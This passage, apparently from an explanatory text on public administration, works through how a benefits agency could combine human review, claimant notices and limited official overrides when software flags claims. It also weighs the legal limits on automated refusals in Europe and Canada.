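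The benefits agency could combine several safeguards without adding to its 2,000 review hours. Suppose 9,000 of its 12,000 flags concern only whether income is above the limit, and the other 3,000 call for discretion. Officials could spend half an hour on each of the 3,000, using 1,500 hours. The agency could send the other 9,000 claimants a notice showing the wages and their source, then wait two weeks before refusing the claim. Officials would examine the claims of people who replied, and the remaining 500 hours would cover 3,000 replies, a third of the 9,000, at 10 minutes each.

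This plan would give officials more time for the decisions that most need human review and let claimants point out wrong wage figures. It would fail people who did not open the letter, so the agency should try to phone them and have officials check a sample of the unanswered cases. This would take extra time. In Europe, the agency would need a law authorising the automated refusals. In Canada, the plan would break the rule for impact levels III and IV.

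Other combinations do conflict. Publishing all the source code may help people evade fraud checks, and letting officials show mercy makes decisions less consistent. An agency could reduce the harm from inconsistency by letting officials override the software only in the claimant's favour. Officials could then never leave a claimant worse off than the software would have, but some claimants would still get more lenient officials than others.
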